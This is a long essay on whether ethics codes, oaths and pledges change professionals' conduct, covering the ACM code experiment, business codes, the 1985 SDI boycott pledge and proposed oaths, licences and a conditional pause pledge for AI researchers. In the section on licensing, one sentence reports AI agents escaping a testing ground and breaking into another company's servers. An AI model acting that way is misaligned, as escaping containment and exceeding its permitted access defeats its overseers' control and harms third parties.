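The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people who work in computing, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. It describes the code as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill set out to test this claim in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), because they believed nobody had done so.

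Researchers asked 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. A randomly chosen group read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

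Everyone then considered eleven situations and chose one of two actions in each, or said they were unsure. Seven came from questions programmers had posted online, on matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. The other four came from a 1998 study of business students by Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard, who had also found that a code made no difference.

Two of the situations resembled recent scandals. One was based on an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo before joining a rival. The other resembled the Volkswagen affair, in which software detected when regulators were testing a diesel car and temporarily reduced its emissions. The published counts for the worse choice in each are below.

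| Group | Would take data home | Would write software to evade a test |
|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 0 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| Students not shown it | 1 of 34 | 7 of 34 |
| Professionals shown the code | 5 of 49 | 21 of 49 |
| Professionals not shown it | 6 of 56 | 21 of 56 |

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the eleven situations, for students or professionals. The researchers tracked whether students opened the web page with the full code, and leaving out the two who had barely looked at it did not change the result. Among the professionals, 40% were willing to write the test-evading software, and the share was slightly higher among those who had seen the code.

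The students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire did answer differently. None of these 19 had chosen to write the software, while 12 of the other 44 had. McNamara and colleagues suggest that familiar scandals might influence developers more than principles do. But the students weren't randomly assigned to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics. The idea is still worth testing, because presenting real cases in which cheating was punished reduced cheating in the Chinese quiz experiments.

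### What the null result means for oaths

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Among professionals, 43% of those who saw the code and 38% of the others would have written the test-evading software. The code's true effect could range from a reduction of about 13 percentage points to an increase of about 24. To reliably detect an effect as small as the one in the large online studies of honesty oaths, an experiment needs more than 900 people in each group, and this one had 78 and 90.

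The comparison group had also read that the company valued strong ethical standards. If that sentence made people think about ethics, the experiment measured only what the ACM code added to it. The researchers had also favoured situations on which people in a pilot study disagreed, reasoning that nobody needs a code for an easy choice. That makes sense, but a general code may not settle a hard choice either, because someone told to respect privacy still has to decide how much data is too much.

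Participants had nothing to gain from a bad decision and no manager pressing them to make one. They reported what they thought they would do, which may differ from what they would do. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, pooled earlier research on unethical decisions at work and found, to their surprise, that several factors predicted behaviour better than they predicted intentions. Studies of intentions may therefore miss part of an effect.

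None of the programmers promised anything, so we can infer little from the result about what would happen if they swore to follow the code. Advisers in the card game described earlier all had instructions to announce the true number of stars, but many more of them consistently did so after swearing to be honest. A rule that people ignore when they only read it may therefore affect them once they have promised to follow it. Reading alone can sometimes change behavior too, since the medical students in Munich gave away more money after just reading the Declaration of Geneva.

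The experiment is evidence against the idea that a company can greatly change its developers' decisions by showing them a code. If the code had reduced the share of professionals willing to write the cheating software by 30 percentage points, the researchers would very probably have detected the drop.

No direct retest of the ACM code seems to have appeared since 2018, but later research suggests why general principles have little influence on programmers. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a paper on how computing students choose jobs, reviews some of this research. A 2022 study by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi found that students on a computing ethics course seldom used the theories they had learned when making decisions. Widder and Nafus reported in 2023 that software engineers considered the ethical consequences of AI systems too remote from their own work, because other people would turn their component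 into a product. In related research, engineers who saw a problem often lacked the power to fix it, because they were usually concerned about how others would use the technology.

A promise not to pass faulty material suits a bridge because the harm would come from a fault in the bridge itself. A face-recognition program can work perfectly and still do harm when certain customers use it. Its programmer could refuse to work on it, but could not reject it as bad workmanship.

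### Having a code and enforcing it

Companies have written codes of conduct for their employees for about a century, and researchers have studied these far more than the ACM's code. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) covers 79 studies of whether such codes work. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% found no significant relationship, and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm.

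These percentages are hard to interpret because a survey of 101 employees at two hotels counts as much as a study of hundreds of companies. Also, 61% of the studies relied on people's perceptions of conduct at work, and managers asked about their own company's code tend to approve of it.

Only four studies used more or less objective data. In one, Mathews compared 485 American manufacturers and found that those with codes faced slightly fewer civil actions from federal agencies between 1973 and 1980, a difference that could have been due to chance. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that a company in legal trouble has an extra reason to write a code, which would hide some of the benefit. A study that Kaptein co-wrote found that damage to company vehicles at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had fallen by 25% six months after the airport introduced a code. But a before-and-after figure from one airport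 cannot rule out other causes, and Kaptein has helped more than 40 companies develop codes.

Kaptein and Schwartz also criticise experiments in which students make decisions immediately after reading a code. They say this oversimplifies how codes influence people, and that research on students tends to produce more negative results than research on employees. The criticism also applies to the ACM experiment, although its professionals responded no better than its students. A code may work over several years, as managers refer to it and employees see what happens to people who break it.

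A code may also have less influence than a manager. In an experiment that Ford and colleagues published in 1982, participants imagined that their boss had made a large error in a report and wanted them to sign the false version. One group learned that the company's code gave amnesty to employees who told the truth to the boss's superior, and the other that the code did not cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Kaptein and Schwartz object that this shows only that the boss had more influence than the code, but a code has to overcome that influence to change what an employee in that position does. According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at Volkswagen objected to management about the emissions software but did not go to the authorities.

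Kish-Gephart and colleagues distinguished having a code from enforcing it, which many earlier studies had not done. Having a code showed no detectable relationship with unethical choices, but employees made fewer such choices where their employer enforced it. In *Toward Effective Codes*, Kaptein (2011) similarly found that the existence of a code explained very little of the variation in unethical behaviour that people observed at work. When Kaptein added the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether managers supported it, the model explained 32% of the variation.

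This explanatory model does not prove cause and effect. Companies that enforce their codes may also hire more carefully or put less pressure on staff, and employees who see widespread misconduct may conclude that management doesn't support the code. *Good apples in good barrels* cautions that the pooled finding on enforcement rests on a limited number of studies, and argues that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. If so, enforcement will least influence the people who most need it, and employers will still have to choose their staff carefully.

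A code without enforcement may still do some good, though probably not much. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a University of Maryland dissertation, pooled studies of company crime and found that codes helped to prevent it, as did enforcement and support from top management. The two analyses cover different outcomes, individuals' unethical choices in one and crimes by companies in the other. Both support enforcement, but they differ on whether a code helps without it.

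### Why programmers are hard to hold to a promise

An engineering regulator can enforce its code because an engineer who loses the licence can no longer approve certain work. The ACM has no such power, since most programmers can work without joining anything and a member it expelled could keep the same job. Many programmers have never come across its code. Of the 105 experienced developers in the 2018 experiment, 51 had heard of the ACM and 39 knew it had a code of ethics.

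Licensing has made little headway in software. The council that sets American engineering examinations introduced one for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it. Passing required effort, and almost no programming job required the licence. Under Spence's model, that effort could still have been worthwhile if employers had offered more to people who passed, but apparently they did not.

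A ceremony is much easier to introduce. At Ohio Northern University and the University of South Florida, computing graduates could watch engineers receive their rings but could not take part, because the rules of the Order of the Engineer excluded them. Many complained that they were treated as second-class. *The Need For a New Graduation Rite of Passage*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the two universities created separate promises for them in 2007 and then proposed a national version, the Pledge of the Computing Professional. Its founders wanted to encourage ethical conduct and to make computing graduates feel that they belonged. Those who recite the pledge receive a pin that spells "honor" in computer code. Rice University inducted engineering and computing graduates at a joint ceremony in May 2026.

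The proposal explicitly ruled out licensing or certification, and *The Pledge of the Computing Professional* adds that the organisation leaves defining and enforcing ethics to others. For engineers, those others include a licensing board. A programmer who breaks the pledge may answer to an employer or a court, but the employer often wanted the work that broke it.

Müller, Chiodo and Franklin (2021) point out in *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* that mathematicians are in a similar position. A new doctor swears to a recognised profession with an accrediting body, whereas mathematicians work under many job titles and generally have no such body. Voluntary oaths have not caught on among them. One for researchers in operations, the mathematics of planning and logistics, had only 75 signatures by 2009, several years after its author proposed it.

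Lawmakers could require a licensed signature on some software, such as the program that controls a car's brakes. That program could arguably already fall under the definition of engineering that Laughton gives students, which covers design work that applies engineering principles and concerns the safeguarding of life. But a bridge has a final set of drawings that one engineer can check and seal, while hundreds of people may write a large program, partly from components they did not make, and change it every week after its release. Anyone who wants to license programmers, or AI engineers, would have to decide which version needs a signature and who knows enough about the whole program to sign it.

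## Scientists who pledged to refuse weapons work

In 1985, physicists at two American universities asked their colleagues to pledge not to take money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that critics called Star Wars. The programme followed President Reagan's call in 1983 for a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Unlike an engineer's promise not to pass faulty material, this pledge required scientists to turn down work.

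In the autumn of 1984 the programme set up an office to fund research at universities and small businesses. David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, came to think that the office wanted scientists' names as well as their research. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Seeds of Science Advocacy* (2019), Wright recalled that officials hoped to point to the universities and say that the best scientists were working on the programme. In *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, James Ionson, who ran the office, told Charles that the idea that it was founded partly to win support on campuses was "absolute garbage".

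Wright and Gronlund began circulating a petition among Cornell's faculty in June 1985, according to Physics Today. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the organisers later merged the two. Thomsen (2018) reprints the joint text in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*. Signers declared that no system could reliably defend the American population against a Soviet attack, that a more limited one would speed up the arms race, and that SDI money was likely to restrict academic freedom. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to join them.

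### Who signed and how the government answered

Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. That October, The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'* put the total at nearly 7,000 and reported that nearly 60% had signed at 20 of the top physics departments. Support varied between departments. At Princeton, 42 of 56 physicists and 25 of 42 mathematicians signed, according to The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985), but only a third of Harvard's physicists did.

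Officials played this down. In August 1985 one of Ionson's colleagues dismissed the opposition as "two or three universities", and the office had by then received close to 2,000 applications from academics (The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*). General James Abrahamson, who headed the programme, said that autumn that only "a few diehards" opposed it. A year later he admitted to "losing a little bit" because opponents were signing up people he would have liked on his side. Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of a left-wing magazine, quotes both remarks and a spokesman's claim in October 1987 that the boycott had "absolutely no impact".

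Supporters of SDI formed their own group, which had about 90 scientists by June 1986. Some people who doubted SDI also disliked the pledge. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but argued that academics should judge one another's research on its merits and should not press colleagues to refuse a sponsor for political reasons. Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, replied that political pressure also came from the other side, since politics had decided what the government would fund. The pledge at least left non-signers free to apply for SDI funding. In October 1985, the Tufts University faculty passed a resolution that would have barred anyone from doing SDI research on campus, but the administration did not adopt it.

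### What a signature cost

A signature is evidence of commitment if signing is harder for people who want the money than for people who would refuse it anyway. Some signers stood to lose funding or pay. Donald Probstein, a missile expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought SDI made no sense and eventually refused its funding, but he told the science writer Seth Shulman that he "wasn't brave enough to turn the money down immediately", because other funds were getting harder to find. The computer scientist David Parnas gave up a place on an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day.

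Many other signers gave up little or nothing. The pledge was at first open only to people eligible for SDI money, but the university programme covered 17 narrow research areas, and a physicist who worked on something else had little chance of a grant. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) called the refusal remarkable because many prominent signers could have used the money, but the published totals do not show how many could have. In a department of 100 where 20 members do work that SDI would pay for, 57 could sign without including any of those 20.

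Even scientists who gave up nothing by signing showed that they opposed missile defence, because a supporter would hardly have signed a text condemning it. The best evidence of how strongly they opposed it would be the proportion who signed among laser physicists, computer scientists and others whose work the programme's managers wanted.

In 1985 the director of an Army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered his staff to stop working with scientists who had publicly opposed SDI. In 1986 Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's research chief, said that professors were free to criticise its policies and he was "also free not to give the money". The director withdrew his order after criticism, and the Pentagon said Hicks had been speaking hypothetically. As long as such threats were credible, signing also put a scientist's other military grants at risk, so a signature from someone who held such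 a grant was a stronger sign of commitment.

Pressure from colleagues, however, would have made the signatures less informative. In a department where three-quarters of the members had signed, a doubtful physicist may have found it easier to sign than to explain why not. Ruina objected to this pressure on grounds of academic freedom.

Staff at government and industrial laboratories had little control over who funded their work, and refusing Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) projects could have meant resigning. The organisers of a parallel campaign therefore did not ask them to refuse the work. Instead, more than 2,000 of them signed an open letter urging Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research.

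### Whether it changed anyone's choices

Breaches of this pledge were unusually easy to see. The *Chronicle of Higher Education* published a list of academics who received SDI money, and anyone could compare it with the names of signers. But a signer's name on the list did not prove a breach, because the government had moved some existing grants to the SDI budget without telling the researchers. One researcher at Boston College learned of the change from the list.

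A few people seem to have changed course. Shulman mentions a researcher at Berkeley who had applied for SDI money, then signed the pledge and said he would no longer accept it. James Melcher, who collected signatures from engineers at MIT, said each signature took at least an hour of discussion, which suggests that some signers had not made up their minds. But Zellman Warhaft, a Cornell engineer who opposed SDI, had refused military money throughout his career. For people like him, signing would only have recorded a decision they had already made.

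Total spending doesn't show whether the pledge changed conduct. Robert Krinsky reported in Science for the People that SDI funding to universities, in 1982 dollars, rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, then fell to $101.3 million in 1987. The rise shows that universities still accepted the programme's money despite the boycott. Congress gave the programme much less than it requested for 1987, so the fall may not have been a delayed effect of the pledge.

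Individual records would be more useful, especially records of applications rather than grants, because a scientist who refused to apply and one whose application failed both end up without a grant. As with Australia's voluntary banking oath, researchers would need to know what signers did before they signed. If the signers had never applied for SDI money, the pledge probably recorded a choice they had already made. If they had applied as often as others in their field and then stopped, the pledge may have changed their conduct, although the petition's arguments could have done so without the promise. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

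### Refusal as expert testimony

The organisers did not expect the pledge to leave the programme short of scientists. Only 5–10% of its proposed budget was for universities. Weissman thought that officials wanted academics mainly as advertising, and that the pledge had generated "a tremendous amount of negative advertising" instead. Kogut hoped to slow the programme's growth until Congress had time to reconsider it.

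The pledge gave opponents of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) a way to avoid being counted as supporters. Without it, Congress could easily have misread what scientists thought. The MIT physicist Vera Kistiakowsky warned in the Forum on Physics and Society's newsletter in 1986 that officials would present every accepted grant as a sign of support. Accepting a grant was poor evidence of support. One Cornell engineer used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals, and Kogut told Physics Today in 1985 that few physicists would publicly defend space-based defences even if they wanted the funding.

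Signing the pledge went against the financial interests of at least those scientists who could have received Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) funding. This is a reason to think they were sincere, but not that they were right. SDI's defenders replied that much of the research was secret, so most scientists could not judge it.

A petition also attracts the people who feel most strongly. To correct for this, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. The physicists considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, and two-thirds thought it unlikely to protect the whole population. Opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about it. But the group as a whole favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%. The poll therefore supports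 the signers' technical judgment, but it also suggests that most physicists did not object to the kind of work the signers refused.

Scribner reports in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* that Congress cut the programme's 1987 request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. How much the boycott contributed is unclear. Members of Congress were also upset about the administration's new reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defence, and the letter from laboratory staff had raised similar doubts about feasibility. A congressional aide told Science for the People that he could not separate the effect of the boycott from that of other scientific criticism, "but it all adds up". Few people outside Washington and the universities seem to have heard of the boycott. When Gronlund spoke to almost 300 peace activists in Texas, fewer than half knew about it.

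The pledge probably mattered more as a public statement of scientists' views than as a restraint on its signers. Thousands of physicists refusing money attracted more attention than a poll would have, though a poll could have measured those views more accurately.

### Promises to avoid harm in general

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash Conferences, which bring scientists together to reduce the danger of war. In his Nobel lecture he suggested a voluntary Hippocratic Oath for scientists, which he thought would be particularly valuable at the start of a career. He was glad that the American student branch of Pugwash had taken up the idea. Students who sign its pledge promise not to use their education for "any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment", and to consider the ethical implications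 of their work before they act.

Others had proposed such oaths before Rotblat. Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad* ("Science for peace and for the benefit of humanity"), surveys these earlier proposals and finds that they were most frequent around 1986, when the number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked. One came from a 1988 symposium organised by physics students in Buenos Aires, and science graduates at the city's university were still using it more than two decades later.

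Both the scientists who boycotted SDI and those who supported it could in good conscience have taken the student pledge never to harm anyone. Supporters signed a statement in November 1985 calling missile defence "morally preferable" to threatening the Soviet Union with retaliation. A weapons designer who believes that deterrence prevents wars could also take the pledge. Other people cannot easily tell when a signer has broken such a promise, whereas an SDI grant left a record. Vague wording may also make signers less likely to keep their promise, since the most effective oaths in the large tax experiment named the exact behaviour.

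A general promise does have advantages. It can last a whole career and cover weapons nobody has yet imagined, while the SDI pledge did not cover other military research. Andy Ruina, a Cornell engineer who refused all Defense Department money, pointed out that many weapons do work, and he considered that a better reason not to build them. A promise to think about consequences may also lead a student to refuse a particular project later. In the same lecture, Rotblat quoted the physicist Hans Bethe's appeal to all scientists to stop developing nuclear weapons, so he evidently saw a use for both kinds of promise.

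One objection to broad oaths is that they could stop legitimate research. The MIT engineer John Trump produced powerful beams of ions and electrons, which interested people who wanted death rays, but he used them for cancer research and to sterilise sewage sludge. A scientist who swore to avoid anything that might cause harm could not have built his equipment. The student pledge partly avoids this problem by ruling out only purposes *intended* to harm. But that wording permits nearly all basic research, including work whose military uses are easy to foresee.

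A pledge that names a funder is clearer, though it can also rule out harmless work. Under the SDI pledge, a signer could not have taken the programme's money to grow semiconductor crystals. The organisers accepted this because they thought even harmless research would lend the programme legitimacy. Signers could still do the same research if they found other funding.

### If someone else will do the work

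In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described the problem of replacement using the example of George, a chemist with a family to support who is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that George would add 10 units of progress to the weapons programme and his replacement would add 8. His refusal then slows the programme by 2 units, not 10. If the zealous replacement would add 12, his refusal speeds it up by 2. Rotblat's departure made no visible difference to the bomb project, which succeeded without him.

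How much a refusal matters depends partly on how scarce the refuser's skills are. Kistiakowsky argued that if the Pentagon could get only second-rate scientists, it would get second-rate research. Ionson reportedly answered that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". That is more plausible for routine measurements than for a problem nobody knows how to solve. Robert Sproull, a former university president who supported SDI, called the program probably the hardest technical job of the century and complained that senior scientists were discouraging bright young people from working on it.

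Parnas accepted that his own refusal would not stop the programme. But he wrote that "there will be no program" if everyone who knew it could not produce a trustworthy shield refused. Those who refuse early face the consequences even if others don't follow. A promise that takes effect only when enough people have made it would reduce that risk, an idea that also appears in proposals for AI researchers.

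Even a united profession may not be able to prevent a weapon. In 1957, 18 leading West German scientists publicly refused to help make or test nuclear weapons. Science for the People credits them with stopping a government bomb project, but the following year the West German parliament voted to equip the country's forces for nuclear weapons within NATO. American warheads, which stayed under American control, made German ones less necessary.

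Refusing can have an effect even when someone else does the work. If a well-known laser physicist turns down a grant and explains why, Congress learns something about the programme even if another physicist takes the money. Williams replied differently. He thought that calculating outcomes leaves out George's integrity, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and not only for what happens. On that view, George may have good reason to refuse even if the laboratory hires someone worse.

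People inside a programme may also have to choose between keeping their influence and withdrawing their support. Roy Woodruff, who managed X-ray laser research at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, gave up that post in October 1985. He said he did so because two colleagues had made overoptimistic claims about the lasers to President Reagan and other policymakers, and staying would have lent them his credibility. He remained at the laboratory but said it had demoted him to an entry-level analyst's job with no assignments that would give him visibility.

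## Proposed oaths for AI researchers

The missile defence pledge covered one programme, and breaches were easy to see. Most of the pledges proposed for AI researchers would cover a whole career, and their proponents have seldom explained who would check whether researchers kept them.

### Three oaths and a licence

In *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, Siafakas (2021), a professor of thoracic medicine in Crete, proposes one of the most ambitious oaths for AI researchers. Computer science students, programmers, roboticists and others with relevant knowledge would swear it, preferably at graduation or when they earn a licence. They would promise to make AI beneficial, to share what they know about making it safe, and never to use it to develop autonomous, nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They would also promise to prevent professional misconduct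 even at the risk of their lives, and to use AI to improve space travel.

Siafakas believes that people who take an oath are likely to feel bound by it. He suggests that earlier oaths for scientists may have failed because they came after nuclear weapons, too late to stop the arms race. AI researchers could still take an oath before anyone builds a system far more intelligent than humans. His main evidence that this would help is the long use of the Hippocratic Oath and the conduct of doctors during the Covid-19 pandemic. But without a comparison to doctors who had not taken the oath, that conduct does not show what the oath contributed.

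Siafakas mentions that people who break the oath could lose the right to work in AI. Nobody currently needs permission to work in AI, so there is no right to take away. He accepts that personal responsibility is not enough, and calls for ethics committees, regulators with influence over funding, and a treaty that a world court would enforce. These institutions could punish misconduct whether or not the researcher had taken the oath.

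Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, thought of a similar oath for AI engineers after watching her son recite his at a white coat ceremony. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, published in Time, Suskind (2025) calls it the Hinton Oath, after Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI and has warned that people could lose control of it. She wrote the text herself and reports no endorsement from Hinton.

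The Hinton Oath has nine promises. Some would be easy for anyone to make, such as using one's skills to improve human life, but others would be hard to keep. Engineers would promise to state the sources of their training data, which many could not do without breaking their employer's confidentiality rules. They would also promise not to create tools "that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed". Taken literally, this rules out publishing a model for anyone to download, because the developer cannot get the copies back. The harder promises could reveal commitment if somebody checked them, but Suskind proposes no penalty and no body to hear complaints. She offers the text as a starting point for people who know the field better.

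The Oxford Oath came out of a two-day workshop at the University of Oxford organised by OCTAI, a group that studies theology and AI. According to the *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, people who take the oath make their commitments before witnesses and either in the presence of God or "in the light of truth and my conscience". They promise to approach their work with humility, to make it governable, to describe it honestly and to build with restraint. OCTAI intends the oath for scientists, engineers and others in the AI industry, including secular people. The 22 participants it lists were mostly theologians, philosophers and other academics, along with a data scientist and the founder of a language-technology company. None of their biographies mentions a job at a leading AI laboratory.

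As of April 2026, the Oxford Oath was still a public draft. People could sign the accompanying open letter, but the organisers had not yet arranged a formal way to swear the oath. Signing the letter is a pledge of support that commits signatories to little. They say they will "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" when it conflicts with their profession's demands, and acknowledge that some people have much less freedom to speak out than others. This provision is humane, but it could let someone who stayed silent about a dangerous product believe they had kept their word.

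*AI's Hippocratic Oath*, by the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025), mainly proposes an enforceable licence, despite its title. Engineers would need an accredited education and proof of competence before they could build commercial AI products. They would have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards, and a tribunal could suspend them or take away their licence. People harmed by an AI product could also sue the engineers for malpractice.

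| Proposal | Who would take part | A duty that others could check | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siafakas | Students, scientists and programmers | Not developing weapons with AI | Possible loss of the right to work in AI, with no existing body to impose it |
| Suskind | AI engineers | Stating the sources of training data | No stated penalty |
| OCTAI | AI scientists, engineers and others in the industry | Describing one's work honestly | No stated penalty |
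| Sharma | Engineers who build commercial AI | Auditing training data for bias and privacy violations | Discipline, loss of licence or a malpractice suit |

The first three proposals depend mainly on conscience. In experiments without penalties, honesty oaths had a small effect, and they worked best when they were specific and came just before a decision. A graduate's promise to benefit humanity is neither specific nor made just before a decision. Nobody appears to have tested any of these oaths on AI researchers.

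### How a licence would work

Sharma begins with a failure of competence during the pandemic, when companies and researchers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose Covid-19 or predict its course. A review of 62 of these models found none fit for clinical use, but hospitals had already used some tools of this kind on patients. Many of the developers presumably wanted to help, so a promise of good intentions would not have corrected their mistakes.

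A licensing board would first have to decide which mistakes count as malpractice. Courts would compare an engineer's decision with the customary practice of competent engineers, as they do with doctors. This would protect a careful engineer whose product failed anyway, or one who took a minority view that respectable experts shared. It would protect the public less if the whole field were careless in the same way, because that carelessness would then be the customary practice.

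Sharma therefore wants the profession to write strict standards and keep them up to date, as American psychiatrists do with their diagnostic manual. That manual took thousands of experts six years to prepare. An AI standard that took six years would be out of date before it was finished, so AI engineers would need something shorter that they could revise often, such as a rule about which tests a model must pass before release.

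The proposal also addresses how to assign responsibility when hundreds of people may work on one program. In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The lead engineer argued that others were responsible for their own parts of the design, but a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer who sealed the design was responsible for all of it. Sharma would similarly hold the person who gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests. That person would have a strong reason to demand evidence from colleagues before signing.

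But the licence would cover the practice of AI engineering, not research. Sharma compares researchers in laboratories with scientists who study new treatments without practising medicine. The comparison works less well for advanced AI, which can do damage before anyone sells it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. If the licence applied only to finished products, the people who design and run such tests might not need one.

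Licensing boards can also fail to discipline their own members. Sharma concedes that American medical boards are short of staff and money and tolerate poor care, and that doctors have used their control of boards to keep competitors out. Her remedies include a well-funded federal board with as many outsiders as practising engineers, and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. These changes would make enforcement less dependent on engineers' willingness to punish colleagues.

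### A promise to stop if others stop

None of these proposals would require researchers to stop developing advanced AI, but the May 2026 post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* outlines a pledge that would. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees at every leading laboratory made the same promise. The author leaves both numbers open and suggests counting seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

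Signers could resign, take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The author took the idea partly from synthetic biologists who voluntarily halted work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

The proposed pledge would begin with a survey asking employees whether they would sign any version of it. If enough were willing, a secure website would collect real names and keep them secret unless the number of signers reached a threshold. Until then, the public would see only the number of signers at each laboratory, under labels such as "Org. A". The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up.

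An example with invented numbers shows why a threshold could help. Suppose a researcher values a joint pause at 30. If she stopped alone, she would achieve nothing and lose 40, because her employer would probably dismiss her. If she stopped with hundreds of colleagues, she would lose only 10, because the laboratories could not easily replace them all. If each of the seven laboratories has an independent 80% chance of reaching its number, the chance that all of them do is 0.8^7, or about 21%, rounded to 20% in the table.

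| | Stop now and hope others follow | Promise to stop if others do |
|---|---|---|
| Enough others join (20%) | 30 − 10 = 20 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Too few join (80%) | −40 | 0 |
| Average result | −28 | 4 |

The researcher would stop unconditionally only if she believed that the chance of enough others joining was above two-thirds. With the conditional pledge, she gains by signing at any chance above zero, so she has reason to sign even if no one else has. A higher threshold would protect signers more, since more of them would act together, but they would be less likely to reach it.

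Even once the threshold is met, each signer may be tempted to keep working while the others stop. In the example, someone who did this would benefit from the pause without giving anything up, and would end up 10 better off than someone who kept the promise. Colleagues might notice, because the website would by then have published the names. A signer who would feel bad enough about breaking a promise would also stop, and here a solemn oath might work better than a form on a website.

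The chance of a pause also depends on which laboratories must take part. If Alibaba and DeepSeek each had only a 10% chance of reaching the threshold, the chance of a pause would fall to about 0.3%. Leaving out these two Chinese companies would raise it to 33%, but American researchers might value a pause much less if the two kept working. A commenter on the post estimated that some less careful laboratories were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a long pause would need their researchers too.

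Researchers may also matter less than they used to. The same commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power than on people. The author replied that laboratories still needed their researchers, but that the researchers might be losing their chance to have a major impact. As AI systems take over more of the research, a walkout will slow it less.

### Names, employers and visas

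The website would have to confirm, without alerting the employer, that each signer works at a laboratory. An email to a work address would confirm this, but the employer might see the message. The author knows of no way to check a work address without risk. If a leak would mean a loss of 40 for the researcher in the example, a 10% chance of one would cancel her expected gain of 4, and at any higher chance she would do better not to sign.

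Organisers also need to keep out false signers, such as people who want to make support look larger. In principle, an employer could ask loyal staff to sign so that the pledge reached its threshold sooner and the sincere signers' names became public. One laboratory could not do this alone, because the threshold applies to all seven.

Signers' identities are much easier to verify when employers approve. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the petition, says the organisers verified signers' identities, Anthropic's chief executive signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it.

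Most employees of those two companies therefore risked little by signing, since they promised no action and agreed with their employers. Signing probably took more courage at Meta, where the chief scientist signed but the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the idea. The petition shows that many people close to the technology want a way to slow it down, but not how many would give up pay to do so.

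The conditional pledge would be a better test of that, though not as good as its author hopes. A researcher who is sure the threshold will never be met risks only a leak by signing. Secrecy reduces this problem somewhat, because nobody can sign just to impress others. The author also suggests that a failed pledge would strengthen the case for regulation by showing that researchers are reluctant to act. But the pledge could also fail because researchers did not trust the website.

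For some people, the threshold would remove the risk of signing early, but the pause itself would still be too great a sacrifice. Researchers on H-1B work visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them. If joining the pause set such a researcher back 35 instead of 10, she would end up 5 worse off even if everyone else joined, so she would not sign. Researchers in China might lose their jobs and also draw the government's attention. The number of signers would therefore be lower than the number of people who wanted a pause. A fund to replace lost pay would help those without savings, but it could not extend a visa.

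### Whether medicine is a good model

By 2019, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt (2019) argued that AI development lacked four things that made such principles useful in medicine.

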